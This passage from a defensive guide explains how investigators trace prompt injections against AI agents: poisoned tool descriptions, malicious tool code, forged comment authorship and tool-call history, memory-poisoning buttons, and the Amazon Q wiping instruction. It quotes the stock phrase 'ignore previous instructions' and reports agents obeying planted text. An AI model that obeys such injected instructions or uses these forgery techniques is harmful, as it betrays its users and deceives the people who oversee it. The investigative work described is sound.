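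Removing the whole mail tool would be a poor test, because the agent then couldn't send the contract whether the instruction came from t1 or e2. The replay also has to begin at the start of the session, because t1 could have affected every later step. The suspected text should stay in the description for the comparison run, since the InjecAgent test suggests that moving an instruction can change whether it works.

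When the agent has many tools, the investigator can start by neutralising all the third-party descriptions at once. If that stops the email, the investigator can then narrow the search by server and then by tool.

In the original supplier incident, the agent would still send the contract if the investigator neutralised t1, but not if e2 were removed. In the rug-pull variant, neutralising t1 would stop the agent from sending the contract, and removing e2 would not.

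### Why two tracing tools would miss t1

Judging from their published designs, NeuroTaint and AgentTracer probably couldn't identify t1 as the source without modification. Neither paper reports a test with a poisoned tool description.

As Cai and colleagues and Yao and colleagues describe them, both tools look for sources in tool results, but t1 enters the context without any tool call. The logs AgentTracer requires don't necessarily contain tool definitions, so it might correctly mark the outgoing email as unauthorised but find no outside item to trace it to.

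One possible modification is to record each server's tool list as the result of an extra call at the start of the session. AgentTracer would also have to include that entry in every log segment it examines. NeuroTaint might then produce more false alarms, because the description of a mail tool resembles a request to send mail. Nobody appears to have tested either change.

### When the tool's code is malicious

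A tool can also have an accurate description but malicious code. Suppose the mail tool sends the employee's message to the right person but secretly sends a copy to an attacker. The agent's log would show the correct recipient and attachment, and nothing in the context would explain the second copy. Ablation wouldn't help, since the agent made a legitimate call. A replay with stored tool results wouldn't run the malicious code.

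| What the attacker changed | Did the model read it? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's description or parameter descriptions | Yes | Stored context, tool definitions and reruns |
| The text a tool returns | Yes | Tool results |
| The start command in a configuration file | Not necessarily | File history and process records |
| The server's code or a package it uses | No | Package files, network records and the server's own logs |

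If the tool's code is malicious, the investigator needs a hash of the package, because the hash of the tool definition may not have changed. The company's mail records could reveal the extra recipient if the message passed through its mail server. If the company runs the tool server, it may be able to match the agent's call to the server's log. The July 2026 protocol documents a way to pass OpenTelemetry trace identifiers between the agent and the server.

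Another approach is to repeat earlier calls and compare the results. *ProbeID* (2026) tested this with recorded calls over 77 days. In an experiment with replaced tools, checking their behaviour reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. But in the final replay of the 77-day test, the method accepted four of seven changes, three of them in tools with only one recorded call to compare. Results can also differ for harmless reasons. A weather tool's current readings changed constantly, and a file tool returned a different list of directories because of a change on the test machine. Comparing results also won't detect a tool that secretly copies emails but returns the usual delivery confirmation.

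## Finding out who planted the instructions

After finding the item that carried the instruction, an investigator needs to find out who put it there. Four parties can be involved: the owner of the page or repository, the account that added the text, the person behind that account, and whoever benefits if an agent obeys. Suppose someone posts a comment on a shop's website instructing shopping agents to buy from a rival. The shop owns the page, the comment came from a customer's account, the person using the account was a stranger who had stolen the password, and the rival gets the sales, perhaps without knowing why.

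In the supplier incident, one dishonest employee of the supplier could have sent e2, put the address on w1 and received the contract. An intruder with stolen passwords could have done the same, which would make the supplier another victim. The agent's log would look the same in both cases.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Without anyone's help, an investigator can often identify the account used to plant the instructions, but linking that account to a person usually requires records that belong to a platform or service provider.

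| Evidence | What a private investigator can usually get | What needs the provider's help or a court order |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Full headers and the results of sender checks, from the company's own mail server | Login records for the sending account |
| Shared document | The version history, with access to the document | Login records for the account that made the edit |
| Repository | Commits, signatures and public events | The network address and credential behind each change |
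| Domain name | The registrar and the registration date | The owner's name, if the registrar hides it |
| Server that received the data | Its network address and hosting company | The customer's identity and the stored data |
| Payment link | The link itself | The account holder's identity |

**Email.** Each mail server that handles a message adds a header line with the time and the server it came from. A sender can forge the earlier lines, so the investigator should start from the lines the company's own server added. That server usually also checks the sender's domain. SPF compares the delivering server with a list that the domain's owner publishes, and DKIM verifies a digital signature on the message. DMARC checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM.

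If e2 passes these checks for the supplier's real domain, the supplier's mail system very probably sent it. An intruder using a stolen password could still have written it, so the supplier could look for an unfamiliar login around the time e2 was sent. If an attacker registered a domain that resembles the supplier's, email from it would pass the checks for that domain, because they confirm only that a message came from the domain it names.

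A shared document's version history normally links each edit to an account. The "author" field inside a Word or PDF file is much weaker evidence because anyone can change it. If the history shows that an employee pasted the instruction in from elsewhere, the investigator has to trace that earlier source.

The author's name on a Git commit is also text that anyone can set. A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed the commit, although that person may have stolen the key. The hosting site separately records which account or credential uploaded the commit, and the repository's owner can often see more of that record than the public can.

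**Account records.** A platform may have an account's sign-up address, login times, network addresses and payment details. In the United States, a company can sue an unknown defendant and ask the court for a subpoena to identify the account holder. Federal law generally prevents providers from handing over the contents of private messages in a civil case, so getting those usually takes a criminal investigation and a warrant. Platforms delete old logs, so the investigator should ask the platform to preserve them before deciding whether to sue.

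If the domain that received the contract was registered two days before e2 arrived, it was probably registered for the attack. The receiving server is harder to interpret because it may belong to an innocent company that the attacker broke into, or it may be a public service that only relays the data, as in EchoLeak.

A payment link can be a better lead, since payment companies usually check who their customers are. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found two websites with an instruction to send $5,000 to the same PayPal account. The shared account connects the two sites more firmly than similar wording would, but it doesn't prove that the account holder wrote the text, because anyone can copy a payment link.

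### When the agent names the wrong author

An agent can misread who wrote a comment even when its log is complete and accurate. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe attacks that disguise an attacker's text as information the agent trusts, such as the name of a comment's author. They write the effect as

$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I,(D_T,\,D_U\Vert D_A)\big)\approx\mathrm{LLM}\big(I,(D_T\Vert D_A,\,D_U)\big)$$

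Here $I$ stands for the agent's instructions, $D_T$ for trusted data such as author names, $D_U$ for untrusted data such as comment text, and $D_A$ for the attacker's addition, while ‖ means that one text is embedded in another. The attacker can write only in the body of a comment, but the model responds almost as if the addition were in the trusted fields. In an ordinary injection, the model instead treats the addition as part of $I$.

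The attack works because tools return comments in a structured format, with punctuation marking where each field begins and ends. The attacker writes a comment that imitates this punctuation, followed by text that looks like a second comment by someone else. A conventional program finds only one comment because it follows exact rules about which marks separate fields. A language model interprets the format more loosely and may treat the text as two comments, even if the tool has marked the imitated punctuation as ordinary text.

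In one demonstration, a developer asked a coding agent to apply a fix from a GitHub issue, but only if one of the project's maintainers had recommended it. A stranger had posted a comment that included a fake comment from a maintainer, with a malicious command in it. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were all vulnerable. By default, they ask for approval before running a command, but the reasoning they displayed attributed the fix to the maintainer, so a user would probably have approved it.

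Across six models, this kind of imitation succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests on JSON, a common format for tool results, and in 33.3% to 100% of tests on web page data. Against agents with the best existing defences, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while Agent Data Injection succeeded up to 50% of the time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

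An investigator who relied on the agent's reasoning, or on the user's memory of the approval prompt, would blame the maintainer. AgentTracer might not mark the command as unauthorised, because the user had asked for the maintainer's fix.

If the log contains the tool's original JSON, a conventional parser will return one comment with the stranger's account as its author. But GitHub's command-line tool can also return plain text, where a fake heading may look just like a real one. The investigator should therefore check the author on GitHub itself, or in its archived records if someone has deleted the comment.

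The same trick works in email. Suppose e2 contained what looked like a complete message from the employee's manager. The text at entry 3 would then seem to contain four emails, but the mail server would have only three.

Choi and colleagues also forged an agent's history. A pull request's description imitated a tool call and a harmless result, and the agent merged a malicious change as if it had already reviewed the code. An investigator can detect this by comparing the context with the software's separate list of tool calls, where the forged call would not appear.

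### Preprints with named authors

In the published cases, attribution was most successful when the people who benefited had put their names on the document. In July 2025, Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries.

All of a paper's authors stand to gain from a good review, and any one of them could have added the instruction. A preprint server's history shows who submitted each version and when, and comparing versions can show when the instruction first appeared. But the submitter may not have known that a co-author had hidden it. The editing history of the shared draft would be better evidence, though the authors control access to it.

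The authors' explanations also differed. One co-author told Nikkei that the hidden text was inappropriate, while a professor who had worked on another paper defended such text as a way to counter "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Investigators can't tell from the wording alone whether an author wanted to cheat or to catch someone else cheating.

### Companies that planted recommendations

In a February report, Microsoft (2026) identified the companies that stood to benefit from planted instructions but didn't publish their names. It examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to influence what AI assistants remember. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

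Typically, a company's website had a button to summarise an article with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for the summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that obeyed might recommend the company weeks later, in a conversation with no trace of the original page. As in SearchLeak, the log of the first conversation would record the instruction as the user's own.

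Microsoft says every case involved a real business. It traced the practice to ready-made tools, including a free software package that adds these buttons to websites. The tools explain why unrelated companies used such similar wording, so the similarity isn't a sign of one author. Within a company, the person responsible could be an executive, a marketing agency, or a web developer who installed a plugin without reading its prompt. The company's website records and contracts would be the best evidence of who it was.

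The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many assistants stored the recommendation. A company that wants to know whether its employees clicked such a link can search its web logs for AI assistant URLs containing words like "remember" or "trusted source". Microsoft provides searches for this in its Defender security product, covering up to 30 days. Because a planted memory can outlast those records, the investigator should also check the assistants' saved memories.

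### The Amazon Q extension

In the Amazon Q case, the public evidence identifies an account and a method but not a person. Amazon Q is a coding assistant from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In July 2025, an intruder added code to Q's extension for the editor VS Code. The code was meant to start Q with an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

Zenity's *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public GitHub archives to trace the activity of the account involved. The account opened an issue insulting Q on the morning of 13 July. About 12 hours later, it committed the destructive instruction, and 20 minutes after that it changed the packaging script to include the instruction in public releases but not in test versions. AWS released version 1.84.0 with this change on 17 July and replaced it about 31 hours later. The account has since disappeared from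 GitHub.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the intruder used an access token with more permissions than it needed. A syntax error prevented the malicious code from running. In a second bulletin (2025), AWS explains how the intruder got the token. An automated build could run code from a submitted pull request, and that code could read the token from the build machine's memory.

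AWS refers to the intruder only as a "threat actor". It advises other customers to look for unusual use of their build credentials, which is more reliable than looking for an unfamiliar name on a commit.

An investigator could easily blame a second account by mistake. That account created a file, and about 45 minutes later the intruder put the instruction in it. The intruder also reused one of the account's commit messages for the change to the packaging script. Zenity asks whether the account belonged to a bystander whose work the intruder used as cover, but does not answer the question.

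The evidence only partly supports the intruder's story. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported on 23 July that the intruder claimed to have gained access by submitting a pull request. AWS described the same method two days later, which makes the claim more credible. But Zenity searched the archive for activity by the known account in the extension's repository in June, when the pull request was supposedly submitted, and found none. The intruder may have used another account or sent the pull request to a different repository.

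SC Media repeats the hacker's claim that the code was deliberately defective and meant as a warning. The syntax error is consistent with that, but an intruder who wanted to delete files could have made it by accident.

Outside investigators also had to work quickly. The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be deleting the attacker's pull requests and other public activity. This may have been a sensible way to remove malicious code, but it also removed evidence that outsiders needed. AWS would still have had private records. When researchers later demonstrated another weakness in the same build service, AWS (2026) used its build and cloud activity logs to conclude that nobody else had exploited it, a check that outsiders could not repeat.

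### Injections found on the open web

Most injections on the open web are traced only as far as the website they appear on. Unit 42 published a survey of these injections in March 2026, and Google published one in April. The security company Forcepoint found the examples in its smaller survey, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by searching for stock phrases.

| Survey | What the researchers examined | What they counted |
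|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Web pages in the company's own data, with no total given | 12 numbered cases and one scam advertisement, 22 techniques, and percentages by type |
| Google | Common Crawl, an archive with 2 to 3 billion pages in each monthly snapshot | A 32% rise in malicious cases from November 2025 to February 2026, with no totals |
| Forcepoint | Public websites that contained phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" | 10 verified cases |

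In Unit 42's data, the most common aim was to make an AI produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%. Data destruction followed at 14.2%, and getting past AI content moderation at 9.5%. (The description of Unit 42's chart gives 5.5% for the last figure, but the shares add up to nearly 100% only with the higher one.)

Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" weaponising these injections, whereas Google found mostly pranks and experiments by individual website authors. They differ partly because Unit 42 grades an instruction by the harm it would cause if an agent obeyed, so it rates a command to delete a database as critical even if the author meant it as a joke. Google also found destructive commands but thought them unlikely to work. Neither survey identifies who wrote the instructions, so both infer motives from the pages.

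Google first searched for common injection phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. The method can miss unusual wording, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. Without totals, we can't tell how many more cases the 32% rise represents.

The scam advertisement in Unit 42's survey provides a better lead than most. The page had 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it, and its purchase button led to an online shop. Whoever ran the shop stood to gain from the approval, and the company hosting its checkout might be able to identify them. Unit 42 doesn't know of any confirmed case of such an attack getting past a live ad review system.

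Finding one of these pages in an agent's history doesn't prove that the page caused any harm. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) found that smaller models followed such instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and less often when the input kept the page's structure.

### Stolen accounts, copied text and false flags

Attackers often use other people's accounts and code. KrebsOnSecurity's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) describes a group accused of planting malicious code in hundreds of open-source tools. The group used stolen developer credentials, so its code appeared to come from the tools' own developers. An investigator tracing a prompt injection would face the same difficulties, though this case didn't involve one.

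In May 2026, the source code of the group's self-spreading program appeared online. The group then offered $1,000 to whoever used it in the largest attack. After that, finding the code in a new attack was poor evidence that the original members were responsible. Australian police later arrested two men but didn't name them.

Injected instructions are easy to copy because they are ordinary text and researchers publish examples. Two pages that both tell an AI to ignore its previous instructions are probably unrelated. A shared spelling mistake in an unusual sentence is better evidence of a link, and a shared destination for stolen data is better still. Even then, one attacker may have copied another's text without changing the destination.

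Sometimes investigators can name a group but not its members. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that a group labelled UAC-0099 planted a prompt in a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. Describing the group as "Russia-aligned" doesn't establish who wrote the prompt or whether a government ordered it.

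An attacker can also plant clues that point to someone else, called a false flag. Names, languages and time zones are easy to fake. Whoever used the account in the Amazon Q case posted a complaint in Turkish, for example, but anyone can produce Turkish text with a translation tool. A domain held for years or a payment account that required proof of identity is harder to fake, but criminals can steal or buy these too.

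The party that seems to benefit from the instructions may have been framed. A business could plant instructions to recommend a competitor, then report the competitor for manipulating AI assistants. Before accusing the competitor, an investigator should check whether it controlled the page where the instructions appeared and whether its records show who added them.

In the supplier incident, suppose e2 passed the sender checks for the supplier's domain, and the supplier's website records show that an employee's account added the address to w1 the day before. The investigator can then name the account that sent e2 and the account that edited w1. If the supplier also finds that both accounts logged in from the same unfamiliar network, an intruder becomes the more likely explanation, and the investigator would need the network provider's records to identify them.
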